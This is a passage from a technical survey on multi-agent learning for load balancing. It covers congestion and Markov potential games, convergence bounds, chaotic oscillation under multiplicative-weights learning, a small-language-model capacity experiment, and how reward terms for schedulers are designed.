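Because $y(x-y)$ never exceeds $x^2/4$, the last sum is at most a quarter of the equilibrium cost. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 4/3 of the best allocation's cost. The two-server case reaches this limit, where $x_B = 10$ and $y_B = 5$ make the last sum 25, a quarter of the equilibrium cost of 100.

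Jobs that cannot be split may do worse. For example, three agents might each have their own processor and disk, with the delay on any device equal to its number of users. If each agent uses its own two devices, each waits 2 units and the total is 6. But each agent might also have the option of using the other two agents' processors and the next agent's disk. If all three do so, every processor has two users and every disk has one, so each agent waits $2+2+1 = 5$ units. An agent that returned to its own devices would find three users on the processor and two on the disk, including itself, and would still wait 5 units. The arrangement is therefore stable, although its total delay of 15 units is 5/2 times the minimum. A similar proof, using an inequality for whole numbers, shows that this ratio cannot exceed 5/2 when delays are linear.

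These limits do not apply to servers that slow down sharply as they fill. If B took $m^2/10$ units over each of its $m$ jobs, putting all ten jobs on B would still be stable, at 10 units each and 100 in total. The best split would put six jobs there, for a total of 61.6, so the ratio would rise to about 1.62. A designer who controls the rewards can avoid this loss by changing what each agent's reward penalizes, but proving that the learners converge does not reduce it.

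### Potential functions in a changing system

Agents in a Markov game choose policies rather than single actions, and their choices can affect what happens later. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the potential to this setting. Let $V_s^i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted return when the system starts in state $s$ and the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. A game is a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi_s$ such that, for every agent $i$ and every state $s$,

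$$V_s^i(\pi') - V_s^i(\pi) = \Phi_s(\pi') - \Phi_s(\pi)$$

whenever the joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only in what agent $i$ does. Because the agents now maximise rewards, they climb the potential instead of descending it.

A game in which all agents receive the same team reward is always a potential game, since the common return serves as the potential function. This may partly explain why SIMPPO's agents reached a stable allocation, even though they used neural networks and did not see the whole state.

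When agents have separate rewards, a game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game overall. Leonardos and colleagues show this with an example that has two agents and two states. Agent 1 earns 2 units whenever the system is in state 0, and agent 2 earns 2 units whenever it is in state 1. The agents' actions don't affect the immediate rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the system stays in its current state if the agents choose the same action and switches if they choose different ones. In either state, one agent gains from matching the other's action and the other gains from avoiding a match, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has at least one equilibrium without randomness, so this game cannot be a Markov potential game.

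They also give a simple sufficient condition, which is that every state is a potential game and the agents' actions do not affect which state comes next. A group of servers would meet it if outside demand changed regardless of what the servers did and every job finished within one time step. The condition fails if jobs from one step lengthen the queue in the next.

### The convergence theorem

In the main theorem of Leonardos and colleagues, each of $n$ agents keeps a table of the probability of each action in each state. In every round, all agents update their tables at once:

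$$\pi_i \leftarrow \text{Proj}\big(\pi_i + \eta\, \nabla_{\pi_i} V^i(\pi)\big).$$

The agent moves its probabilities a short way, set by the step size $\eta$, in the direction that most increases its own return. The projection then adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to 1 in each state. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the largest number of actions any agent has, and $\Phi_{\max}$ a bound on the potential. With

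$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2n\gamma A}, \qquad T = \frac{16\, n\gamma M^2 S A\, \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \epsilon^2},$$

the agents reach, in at least one of the first $T$ rounds, a joint policy from which nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching alone. The constant $M$ measures how well the starting states cover the system. It is the largest ratio, over all states and policies, between how often a policy visits a state and how often the system starts there.

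The potential $\Phi$ is defined so that when agent $i$ changes its policy $\pi_i$ slightly, its return and $\Phi$ change by the same amount. The two therefore have the same gradient with respect to $\pi_i$, and the agents' separate updates add up to one gradient step on $\Phi$, even though no agent has access to $\Phi$. This removes the usual difficulty of non-stationarity.

A gradient step can still overshoot if the slope changes quickly. Leonardos and colleagues bound how fast the slope of $\Phi$ can change and choose $\eta$ small enough that every step raises $\Phi$ by an amount that depends on how far the policies move. Since $\Phi$ has an upper bound, at least one step must be very short.

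The proof must then show that a very short step means the agents are near an equilibrium. This part is subtler, because a gradient method can stop at a poor local solution. But when the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and earlier work had shown that such problems have no poor local solutions if the starting states cover the system. An agent that can gain little from small changes to its policy can therefore gain little from any change.

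The theorem requires an exact potential, a finite set of states that every agent observes, and exact gradients. Even under these conditions, there may be several equilibria with different returns, and the agents may end up at any of them.

When agents estimate their gradients from sampled experience, Leonardos and colleagues require each agent to choose at random some of the time. The number of rounds then grows as $1/\epsilon^6$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the permitted gain $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of rounds by 64 instead of 4.

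Even with exact gradients, the guarantee is impractical. For eight agents with four actions each, two states and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a step size of about 0.000000016. If $M$, $\Phi_{\max}$ and $\epsilon$ all equal 1, $T$ is about 10 trillion rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the agents can converge much sooner.

### Larger steps and other update rules

One reason for slow learning is that the gradient for a state is proportional to how often the agents visit it. If $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time they spend in state $s$, the gradient for action $a$ is

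$$\frac{d(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{Q}_i(s,a),$$

where $\bar{Q}_i(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return from that action, averaged over what the others might do. An agent therefore hardly changes its behaviour in a rare state, such as a sudden overload. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, dropped the factor $d(s)/(1-\gamma)$ and updated the policy with $\bar{Q}_i$ alone.

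They measured progress by Nash regret, the most any agent could gain by switching alone, averaged over all rounds. Depending on the step size, their bound on Nash regret falls as $T^{-1/4}$ or $T^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds at the first rate and four times as many at the second. The number of states no longer appears explicitly in the bound, but it can still affect the bound through how well the starting states cover the system. In a version that learns from samples and estimates returns with a linear function instead of a table, the number of samples grows as $1/\epsilon^5$.

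Ding and colleagues then tested the new rule in a small congestion game. It converged quickly with a step size of 0.002, while the method of Leonardos and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001 and failed to converge at 0.001 or above. The 20-fold difference overstates the improvement because the two step sizes multiply different quantities. With a discount factor of 0.99, the older rule's step size of 0.0001 is equivalent to $0.01\,d(s)$ in the new rule, where $d(s)$ is the share of discounted time spent in state $s$. The older rule therefore takes a larger step in any state that takes up more than a fifth of the discounted time. In a state that takes up 1% of it, the new rule's step is 20 times larger.

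Fox, McAleer and colleagues, in *Independent natural policy gradient always converges in Markov potential games* (2022), took another route. The natural gradient measures a policy change by its effect on the probabilities of actions. In its simplest form, the agent multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\, \bar{A}_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

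where $\bar{A}_i(s,a)$ is the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. This rule also leaves out the visit frequency. Etesami summarises the result as convergence of the policies themselves with constant learning rates, which is stronger than a promise about one unidentified round. On the other hand, it holds only in the limit and gives no number of rounds.

Ding and colleagues add that this convergence result applies only to isolated fixed points, meaning resting points of the learning process with no others arbitrarily close by. Even the two-server case has equilibria that are not isolated. With nine jobs on B, the tenth agent faces 10 units on either server, so any probability of choosing B is stable.

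An agent may not know whether the others share its interests, and ordinary gradient learners can diverge when one side's gain is the other's loss. For two agents, Ding and colleagues proved that a modified rule, with a slowly updated estimate of future returns, reaches equilibrium in both these games and games with a common reward. The modified rule is slower, and halving the error bound takes 64 times as many rounds. Other researchers have extended the theory to average rewards and to constraints such as service targets.

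### The eight-agent experiment

Ding and colleagues based their congestion game on the same example that Leonardos and colleagues used for their experiment. In that experiment, eight agents repeatedly choose among four facilities, A to D. The system has a safe state and a "distancing" state. In the safe state, an agent at facility $k$ earns $w_k$ times the number of agents there, and the weights rise from A to D. If more than four agents gather at one facility, the system moves to the distancing state, where every agent's reward is lower by a large constant. It returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two agents.

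The agents updated their policies from batches of 20 episodes, each 20 steps long. With a step size of 0.0001, all ten runs reached the same allocation. In the safe state, four agents used each of the two most valuable facilities, C and D, and in the distancing state, two agents used each facility. The runs also converged when each agent had its own random step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005. At 0.001, the agents did not converge consistently. The step size of 0.0001 was several thousand times larger than the one in the theorem, so the theorem's bound is very conservative.

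Within either state, an agent earns more when others join it, whereas a job on a shared server usually runs more slowly when other jobs join it. Crowding does harm only by changing the state, so the set-up is closer to a service that throttles all its users after they exceed a quota than to a queue that lengthens with every job. It shows that independent learners can coordinate to avoid a shared penalty, but it provides little evidence about ordinary load balancing.

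It isn't a clean test of the theorem either, because the agents' choices determine the next state, so the game does not meet the simple sufficient condition for an exact potential. When one agent triggers a change of state, it also changes what the others do next, which can stop its own return from matching a common potential.

### Servers whose condition depends on load

The same difficulty arises whenever heavy use leaves a server hot, fragmented or backed up. Researchers call such a system a Markov congestion game, in which the agents play a congestion game at each step and their use of the resources affects the next state. Etesami notes that these games generally have no exact Markov potential.

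An obvious candidate, the discounted sum of the ordinary potential over time, fails because it doesn't always change by the same amount as your own delay. Suppose B can be in a slow state, in which each job takes twice as long. Four jobs are about to run on B, one of them yours, and your current choice determines whether B will be slow. If it is, your own delay rises from 4 units to 8. The potential rises from 70 to 80, which is 6 units more than the rise in your delay, because it also counts part of the harm to the other three jobs.

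A workable alternative is a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, in which the change in an agent's discounted cost and the change in the potential may differ by up to $\alpha$. The definition is useful only if $\alpha$ is small, since any game with bounded costs satisfies it for a large enough $\alpha$. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) showed that Markov congestion games qualify if a small change in usage causes only a small change in the probabilities of the next state. The paper's bound on $\alpha$ falls as the number of agents rises, but it grows with the number of states, and ten servers with five possible conditions each have almost 10 million joint states.

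Etesami's result, from September 2026, removes the number of states from $\alpha$ for a narrower class of games. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (2022) had introduced this class, in which each resource has its own state and the next state depends only on the present one and on the number of users. Let $\delta$ be the largest change that one extra user can make to the probabilities of a resource's next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $n$ agents each use at most $q$ resources and each agent's cost per step lies between 0 and 1, then

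$$\alpha = \frac{4\,nq\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Etesami expects this to be very small in practice, because one user among many should have little effect. But with ten agents, one resource each and a discount factor of 0.9, $\alpha$ equals $3{,}600\,\delta$. An agent's total discounted cost cannot exceed 10, so the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ reaches about 0.003. To reduce $\alpha$ to 0.1, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00003. A machine that occasionally overheats might meet such a limit, but a queue with a predictable service rate would not if the state records its exact length, because one more job almost always makes it longer.

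In the learning method, each agent observes the states of all the resources and its own cost after each step, but not the others' actions or costs. It updates its policy only for the current state, and nobody has to reset the system between rounds. The earlier method for these games was centralised and had to solve a large game at every update. Etesami's agents in effect treat each state as a separate congestion game, estimating the value of an action from its immediate cost alone. This estimate ignores how their choices affect later states, but it is accurate enough when $\delta$ is small.

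With high probability, the average gain available to any agent from switching alone satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\text{Gap}(\pi_t) \le C_1\Big(\frac{\Lambda_T}{(1-\gamma)T}\Big)^{2/15} + C_2\Big(\frac{nq\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big)^{2/3} + c\,\frac{nq\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(1+\frac{q\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $\Lambda_T$ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps $T$. The terms that contain $\delta$ outside the constants do not shrink with more training. They set a floor that disappears only as $\delta$ approaches zero.

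The first term shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 180 times as many steps, ignoring the logarithm. For comparison, *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) gives a total regret of order $T^{4/5}$ for ordinary congestion games when agents see the cost of each resource they use. Average regret then falls as $T^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many steps.

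The number of states also affects the bound through $C_1$. The proof assumes that the agents visit every joint state within $H$ steps with probability at least $p$, and $C_1$ grows with $\sqrt{H/p}$. Visiting every state takes at least as many steps as there are states, so $H/p$ is at least the number of states. For the ten servers with five conditions each, the square root is at least 3,125, and offsetting that factor alone would take about $10^{26}$ steps. As with the earlier theorem, actual learners may need far fewer steps, but an operator can't use the bound to estimate how long a system of this size would take to settle.

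## When learning makes demand oscillate or overload a resource

When agents all switch to the same server at once, they can overload it, which is why the convergence theorems require each update to be small. Mathematicians have worked out when this overshooting happens in a simple model with two resources.

### Two paths and one update rule

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, studied a very large population of agents that repeatedly choose between two paths, which could equally be two servers. Total demand is $N$, and each agent accounts for a negligible part of it. If a share $x$ of the demand takes path 1, the delays are

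$$c_1 = \alpha N x, \qquad c_2 = \beta N (1-x), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

The delays are equal when $x = \beta$. This share, also written $b$, is the Nash equilibrium. It also minimizes total delay, so the price of anarchy is 1 and any waste must come from the agents' failure to settle at it.

The agents learn by multiplicative weights. After each round, every agent multiplies its probability of choosing each path by $(1-\epsilon)$ raised to the power of that path's delay, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate $\epsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. All the agents start with the same probability, so $x$ describes both a single agent's policy and the share of demand on path 1. The next share is

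$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}, \qquad a = N \ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The number $a$ measures how strongly the whole population reacts to an imbalance. It rises with the learning rate. It also rises with demand, because the same imbalance in shares produces a larger difference in delay when the paths carry more traffic. A learning rate that works at night may therefore be too high at the daytime peak.

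### How much demand the rule can take

The stability limit is easiest to derive from the odds of choosing path 1. Dividing $x'$ by $1-x'$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \ln\frac{x}{1-x} - a(x-b).$$

Suppose the share is slightly off balance, at $b+d$. Near $b$, a small change in the share changes the log-odds by about $1/(b(1-b))$ times as much. The deviation after one round is therefore approximately

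$$d' = \big(1 - a\,b(1-b)\big)\,d.$$

If $a\,b(1-b)$ is below 1, the deviation shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, the agents overshoot in every round, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the equilibrium is unstable. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) restates the earlier result that, below 2, the share converges to $b$ from any starting point between 0 and 1.

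With two identical paths, $b$ is 0.5 and the limit is $a = 8$. At a learning rate of 0.1, demand reaches this limit at about 76 units. At 95 units, $a$ is about 10, and a share of 0.60 on path 1 becomes 0.36 in the next round, then 0.70, 0.24 and 0.81. The swings grow until the share alternates between about 0.855 and 0.145. Chotibut and colleagues prove that, for identical paths above the limit, almost every starting share leads to such a two-round cycle.

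| Demand at $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $a$ | Long-run share on path 1 | Average total delay, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 10 | 0.145 and 0.855 in turn | 1.50 |
| 114 | 12 | 0.07 and 0.93 in turn | 1.74 |
| 190 | 20 | 0.007 and 0.993 in turn | 1.97 |

### Why the averages look right

Even when the share never settles, its average over time converges to $b$. Adding up the log-odds equation over $T$ rounds gives

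$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=0}^{T-1} x_n = b - \frac{1}{aT}\left(\ln\frac{x_T}{1-x_T} - \ln\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\right).$$

Chotibut and colleagues show that the share eventually stays within a range that excludes 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is therefore bounded, so dividing it by $T$ gives a term that approaches zero as $T$ grows. Because each path's delay is proportional to its load, the average delays also approach their equilibrium values.

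Long-run averages for each path hide the oscillation, because both paths carry half the traffic and have the same delay on average. At 95 units of demand, that average delay is about 23.7 units, exactly as it would be at equilibrium. But the delay on each path alternates between 40.6 and 6.9 units, and 85.5% of the jobs are on the slower path in every round, so the average job waits about 35.7 units. To see the problem, an operator would have to average over jobs or look at individual rounds.

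The extra cost depends only on how much the share varies:

$$\frac{\text{average total delay}}{\text{lowest total delay}} = 1 + \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)}.$$

A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $b$ has a variance of at most $b(1-b)$, so the long-run ratio never exceeds 2 for two paths with these delays. With identical paths, it approaches 2 as demand grows, because nearly all the agents crowd onto one path and then switch together to the other. This is worse than the 4/3 limit on the ratio of equilibrium delay to optimal delay when delays are linear, even though the equilibrium here is optimal.

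### Unequal paths and unequal agents

The limit on demand is somewhat higher when the paths are unequal, because $b(1-b)$ is largest when $b$ is 0.5. If the equilibrium puts 70% of the traffic on path 1, the limit rises to $a = 9.5$, or about 90 units at the same learning rate. In simulations of unequal paths with demand above the limit, Chotibut and colleagues saw the share of traffic on path 1 alternate between two values, then cycle through four as demand rose, and finally change without a regular pattern.

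Every unequal split provably leads to chaos once demand is large enough. The proof shows that there is a cycle that repeats every three rounds. For a continuous map on an interval, this implies cycles of every length. It also implies an uncountable set of starting points for which any two paths come arbitrarily close and move apart again, infinitely often. Chaos in this sense need not occur from most starting points, and in the simulations the share returns to a regular cycle for some ranges of demand.

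Differences between agents do not always break up the swings. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, gave groups of agents different learning rates and starting probabilities. If all the groups learned slowly enough, the population settled. If all of them learned fast enough and the paths differed, the system was chaotic. In one simulation, 999 groups had values of $a$ between 6 and 42 and an equilibrium share of 0.3. After 20,000 rounds, the groups' choices were still changing erratically.

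The total share again averaged out to its equilibrium value, but an individual group's average share could differ from its own equilibrium value. In a smaller simulation with two groups, total delay rose above its equilibrium level when the system became unstable. The delay was sometimes lower when the load varied chaotically than when it followed a regular cycle.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, found the same kind of instability beyond multiplicative weights, in a much larger family of update rules. They also found games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so a system that settles down in a test started near equilibrium can still behave chaotically from other starting points.

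### Smaller steps and their cost

In the basic model, all agents update at once, use a fixed learning rate, and learn the delay on both paths after every round. The most direct remedy is to reduce the learning rate. With identical paths, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the demand limit from 76 units to about 796.

A learning rate low enough to prevent oscillation at peak demand makes agents adapt slowly when demand is low, such as at night, unless the rate changes with demand. With 10 units of demand on identical paths, agents halve a small imbalance in a little over two rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, but take about 27 rounds at 0.01.

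Theorists often use a learning rate that shrinks with the length of the run, such as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ rounds. This guarantees that an agent's average regret, its extra delay compared with always using the better single path, eventually vanishes. But if $M$ is the largest possible delay, the guarantee for two paths is

$$\text{average regret} < (M+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{T}}.$$

With 1,000 units of demand on identical paths, $M$ is 500. The bound on average regret falls below one unit of delay only after about 174,000 rounds, and doubling the demand roughly quadruples that number. This is a worst-case bound. Chotibut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger bounds exist for learning in games, though these also require more rounds as the largest delay grows.

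They reject the common practice of rescaling all delays to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the regret bound look small only because it measures regret in units of the worst possible delay. They also show that growing demand can undo the benefit of a shrinking learning rate. If the rate in round $n$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, and demand starts high enough and grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, an unequal system stays chaotic forever.

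Chotibut and colleagues defend a fixed learning rate partly as a realistic model of people, who would barely learn if the rate were close to zero. That argument is weaker for software, because a designer can choose the rate. The designer still needs an estimate of peak demand to choose it safely.

### Staggered updates and gentler rules

The agents could also take turns, since one-at-a-time improvements always end at an equilibrium in a congestion game. A milder version lets a random fraction $f$ of the agents update in each round. Near equilibrium, the total share then moves only about $f$ times as far, and the stability condition becomes

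$$f\,a\,b(1-b) < 2.$$

If a tenth of the agents update in each round, the system can handle about ten times as much demand. Randomising who updates therefore has a similar effect to reducing everyone's learning rate.

This works only if the agents react to current delays. In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) studied agents that revise their routes from time to time using old information. Such agents can oscillate even if they act at different moments. If a load report is refreshed once a minute, every agent that acts during that minute responds to the same number, much as if they had all acted at once. According to Fischer and Vöcking, the problem depends on how steeply delay rises with load and how old the information can be. Their agents sample another path and switch to it only with some probability.

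*Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2008) makes the probability of switching depend on how steeply delay rises with load. Each agent samples another agent's choice and may copy it if the expected improvement is large enough. The probability of copying is lower when the delay has a higher elasticity, which is the percentage change in delay for a 1% change in load.

A small change in the update rule can also make a large difference. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares the rule above with a linear version that multiplies each probability by $1-\epsilon c$ instead of $(1-\epsilon)^c$, where $c$ is the expected delay. In the paper's simplest game, two agents share two identical servers, and the delay on a server is half its number of users. If both agents start with the same probability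 and use a learning rate of $1-e^{-10}$, just below 1, the original rule gives the two-path map with $a=10$ and $b=0.5$, so two agents are enough to produce the two-round cycle.

Suppose each of the two agents starts with a probability of 0.60 of choosing server 1. The expected delays are 0.8 on server 1 and 0.7 on server 2. The original rule multiplies the probabilities of choosing servers 1 and 2 by about $e^{-8}$ and $e^{-7}$, which shifts the odds toward server 2 by a factor of 2.7 and lowers the probability of choosing server 1 to 0.36. The linear rule multiplies the same probabilities by about 0.2 and 0.3, which shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5 and lowers the probability of choosing server 1 almost exactly to 0.50.

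Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear rule always lowers the expected potential until the agents reach a resting point, and that it reaches a Nash equilibrium if every option starts with a positive probability. The result covers every congestion game with finitely many agents, even if their learning rates differ. The proof requires $1-\epsilon c$ to stay positive, so the learning rate must be below 1 divided by the largest possible delay. Higher demand therefore still requires a lower learning rate, but the designer can choose a safe rate knowing only the largest delay.

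### Forgetting, risk and missing information

Agents might also give less weight to old delays. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) added a memory-loss parameter $\sigma$, which is 0 when agents keep their full record and 1 when only the latest round counts. With an equilibrium share of 0.4, strong reactions led to chaos under full memory, but when $\sigma$ was 0.5, the worst outcome was a two-round cycle.

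Forgetting made the swings more predictable but did not restore the equilibrium. It makes the equilibrium unstable at lower values of $a$. For identical paths, the limit on $a$ becomes $4(2-\sigma)$, which falls from 8 with full memory to 6 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 4 with no memory. A long record of past delays has a stabilizing effect because one bad round changes it only slightly.

In Metaxas and Sapsis's model, path 1 occasionally suffers a severe disruption, and agents instead use memory to keep a running estimate of this risk, which rises with use of the path. A stable equilibrium can coexist with cycles or chaos, so agents may never reach it from some starting splits between the paths. They suggest that the model could describe agents choosing between servers or communication channels, but they analyse it mathematically and do not test it on either.

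Real agents usually learn only the delay of the option they chose, which may slow their reactions but also makes learning harder. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Both multiplicative weights and a version that learns only from the chosen network failed to settle, and they did worse than a simple greedy rule. The researchers who ran the simulations blamed slow learning, so the cause may not have been the overshooting seen in the two-path model. Overshooting may not explain why the agents on OpenWhisk never settled either, since their training method limited the size of each update.

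### Seven language models and a fixed capacity

Delay in the two-path model rises steadily with load, but some resources work normally until demand exceeds a fixed capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies this situation using small language models. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource with capacity $C$ between 1 and 6. If no more than $C$ agents tried, those who tried scored $+1$ and those who held back scored $-1$. If more than $C$ tried, the scores were reversed.

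The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families and had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each round, a model received the number of agents that had tried in each of the last ten rounds, as a list of digits, and assigned probabilities to the next digit. A separate program, which had access to $C$, added up the probabilities for the digits from 0 to $C$. The total, $m$, was the model's estimate of the chance that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

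$$p\,m + (1-p)(1-m).$$

An agent with $p=1$ follows its model's forecast, and an agent with $p=0$ does the opposite. "Learning" here means that $p$ changes by small random amounts in response to the scores, while the language models' weights stay fixed.

| Version | Language models | Does $p$ adapt? | Groups? | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Calculation |
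| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Calculation |
| 3 | Different | No | No | Experiment |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Experiment |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | Experiment |

Johnson ran each of the last three versions 20 times at every capacity, with 500 rounds per run, and discarded the first 50 rounds of each run. When capacity was 3 or less, the adaptive agents in versions 4 and 5 overloaded the resource more often than the non-adaptive agents in version 3. When it was 4 or more, they overloaded it less often, and almost never at the highest capacities. Version 1 had the least overload when capacity was scarce, and version 2 had the most. Under scarcity, adaptive agents using a mixture of models therefore overloaded the resource less than identical copies did. Johnson's explanation is that identical agents can all move together, much as in the two-path model.

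Version 1 had an important advantage. Each of its agents tried with probability $C/7$, so it was in effect given the ratio of capacity to population. The agents in the experiments were never told the capacity, although the outside program used it to interpret their forecasts. A simple calculation shows how much this ratio matters:

| Capacity | Overload if each agent tries with probability $C/7$ | Overload if each agent tries with probability 1/2 |
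|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that ignored capacity and flipped fair coins would do much worse than version 1 under scarcity and much better when capacity was ample. The two columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, as Johnson's curves do. At a capacity of 1, version 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for coin flips.

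The adaptive agents' starting values of $p$ probably explain the similarity. They were spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so if all seven models make the same forecast, the formula gives an expected demand of exactly 3.5 agents, whatever the forecast or the capacity. Johnson reports that average demand stayed around 3 or 4 in version 5. The low overload at a capacity of 6 therefore came partly from leaving two or three places unused.

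The starting values also complicate the comparison between versions 3 and 4. Every agent in version 3 had $p=1$ and followed its forecast, while version 4 switched on adaptation and had some agents begin by opposing theirs. Either change could account for the difference. Johnson found the same pattern with random starting values of $p$, but these would also average about one half if they were spread evenly.

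The evidence about groups is cleaner because versions 4 and 5 used the same random seeds. Version 5 added a program that let agents join others with similar values of $p$, and they usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left alone. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 but increased it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10. According to Johnson, groups limit how many agents can move together, which prevents the largest surges. When capacity is ample, groups make demand vary more than it would if agents acted alone.

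At a capacity of 1, agents that followed their forecasts in version 5 won 84.2% of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Most of these wins must have come from holding back while others caused an overload, so a high score in this game does not mean that an agent often got to use the resource.

Johnson, who co-founded a consultancy that advises on AI deployment, concludes from the results that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should install identical, cheap software in the cars, but that with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn. He also cites tests in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game. But the cheap software in the comparison performs well because each car tries to charge with probability 2/7, so the city would have to tell the cars how many vehicles and stations there are. The city could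 give the same information to agents that learn, but Johnson did not test this.

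## Turning service goals into a reward

Anyone who trains an allocator has to avoid the mismatch in Johnson's capacity game, where a high score did not imply high use of the resource. Operators want fast responses, busy hardware, low bills and fair treatment, but these goals have to be expressed as a single number for the training algorithm.

### One formula for each goal

| Goal | Usual term in the reward | What the term leaves out |
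|---|---|---|
| Short completion times | Minus the number of jobs in the system, multiplied by the time elapsed | How the waiting is divided among jobs |
| Low tail latency | The maximum score while a high percentile of latency is below a target, and less as it rises | How long the jobs beyond the percentile take |
| High utilisation | The share of allocated processor time and memory in use | Whether jobs are queueing |
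| Low cost | Minus the number of servers, multiplied by their price | The delay in starting new servers |
| Fairness | Minus the variance in utilisation across jobs | Whether every job gets too little |

Designers adjust these terms to make them easier to learn from. If a reward only records whether a target was met, an agent cannot tell from it that it is close to missing the target. *Learning to Remember* (2026), which trains an allocator for small programs on servers near the user, gives the highest latency reward at 20 milliseconds or less. The reward then falls linearly until 50 milliseconds, where a large penalty begins. *SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang, 2025) aims for utilisation of about 80% on graphics processors and 70% on ordinary processors, which leaves some room for surges.

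The variance formula for fairness comes from *Adaptive, Efficient and Fair Resource Allocation in Cloud Datacenters* (2025). The variance is zero when all jobs have the same utilisation, even if they are all starved, so the formula is only useful alongside terms that reward good service.

### Why counting jobs minimises average delay

The formula for completion times looks indirect, because it counts jobs instead of timing them. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, used it to train a scheduler called Decima. After its $k$-th action, at time $t_k$, the scheduler receives

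$$r_k = -(t_k - t_{k-1})\,J_k,$$

where $J_k$ is the number of jobs in the system since the previous action. Multiplying by the elapsed time matters because the scheduler acts at irregular moments. Without it, a policy could reduce its total penalty simply by making fewer decisions.

Over a whole run of length $T$, the total penalty is the area under a graph of the number of jobs against time. Job $i$ raises the graph by one for exactly as long as it stays in the system, a time $W_i$. If $n$ jobs arrive and all of them finish, the area is the sum of these times. Dividing by $T$ gives

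$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T J(t)\,dt = \frac{n}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i.$$

The average number of jobs in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average completion time (Little's law). Customers determine the arrival rate, so a policy can lower the average number of jobs only by lowering the average completion time. In a long run, the jobs still unfinished at the end hardly affect the result, provided the backlog doesn't keep growing.

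The argument fails if the scheduler can dismiss jobs, since dismissing a job also lowers the count. *Adaptive, Efficient and Fair Resource Allocation in Cloud Datacenters* therefore adds a separate penalty for dismissed jobs. Discounting also makes the link inexact, because it weights early waiting more than later waiting.

Reducing the sum of the $W_i$ can increase the largest of them. Suppose a machine has a 10-second job waiting, and a 1-second job arrives at the start of each of the first ten seconds. If the long job runs first, it finishes 10 seconds after its arrival and each short job finishes 11 seconds after its own, for a total of 120 seconds. If the short jobs run first, each finishes in 1 second and the long job finishes in 20, for a total of 30. Running the short jobs first therefore cuts the average completion time from 10.9 seconds to 2.7 but raises the longest from 11 seconds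 to 20.

If short jobs kept arriving every second, the long job would never run under the second policy. Even so, only two jobs would be in the system at any moment, compared with 11 under the first policy once the long job had finished. The job-counting reward therefore favours starving the long job. Decima also starved long jobs when its training covered only fixed batches of jobs.

### Averages, percentiles and fairness

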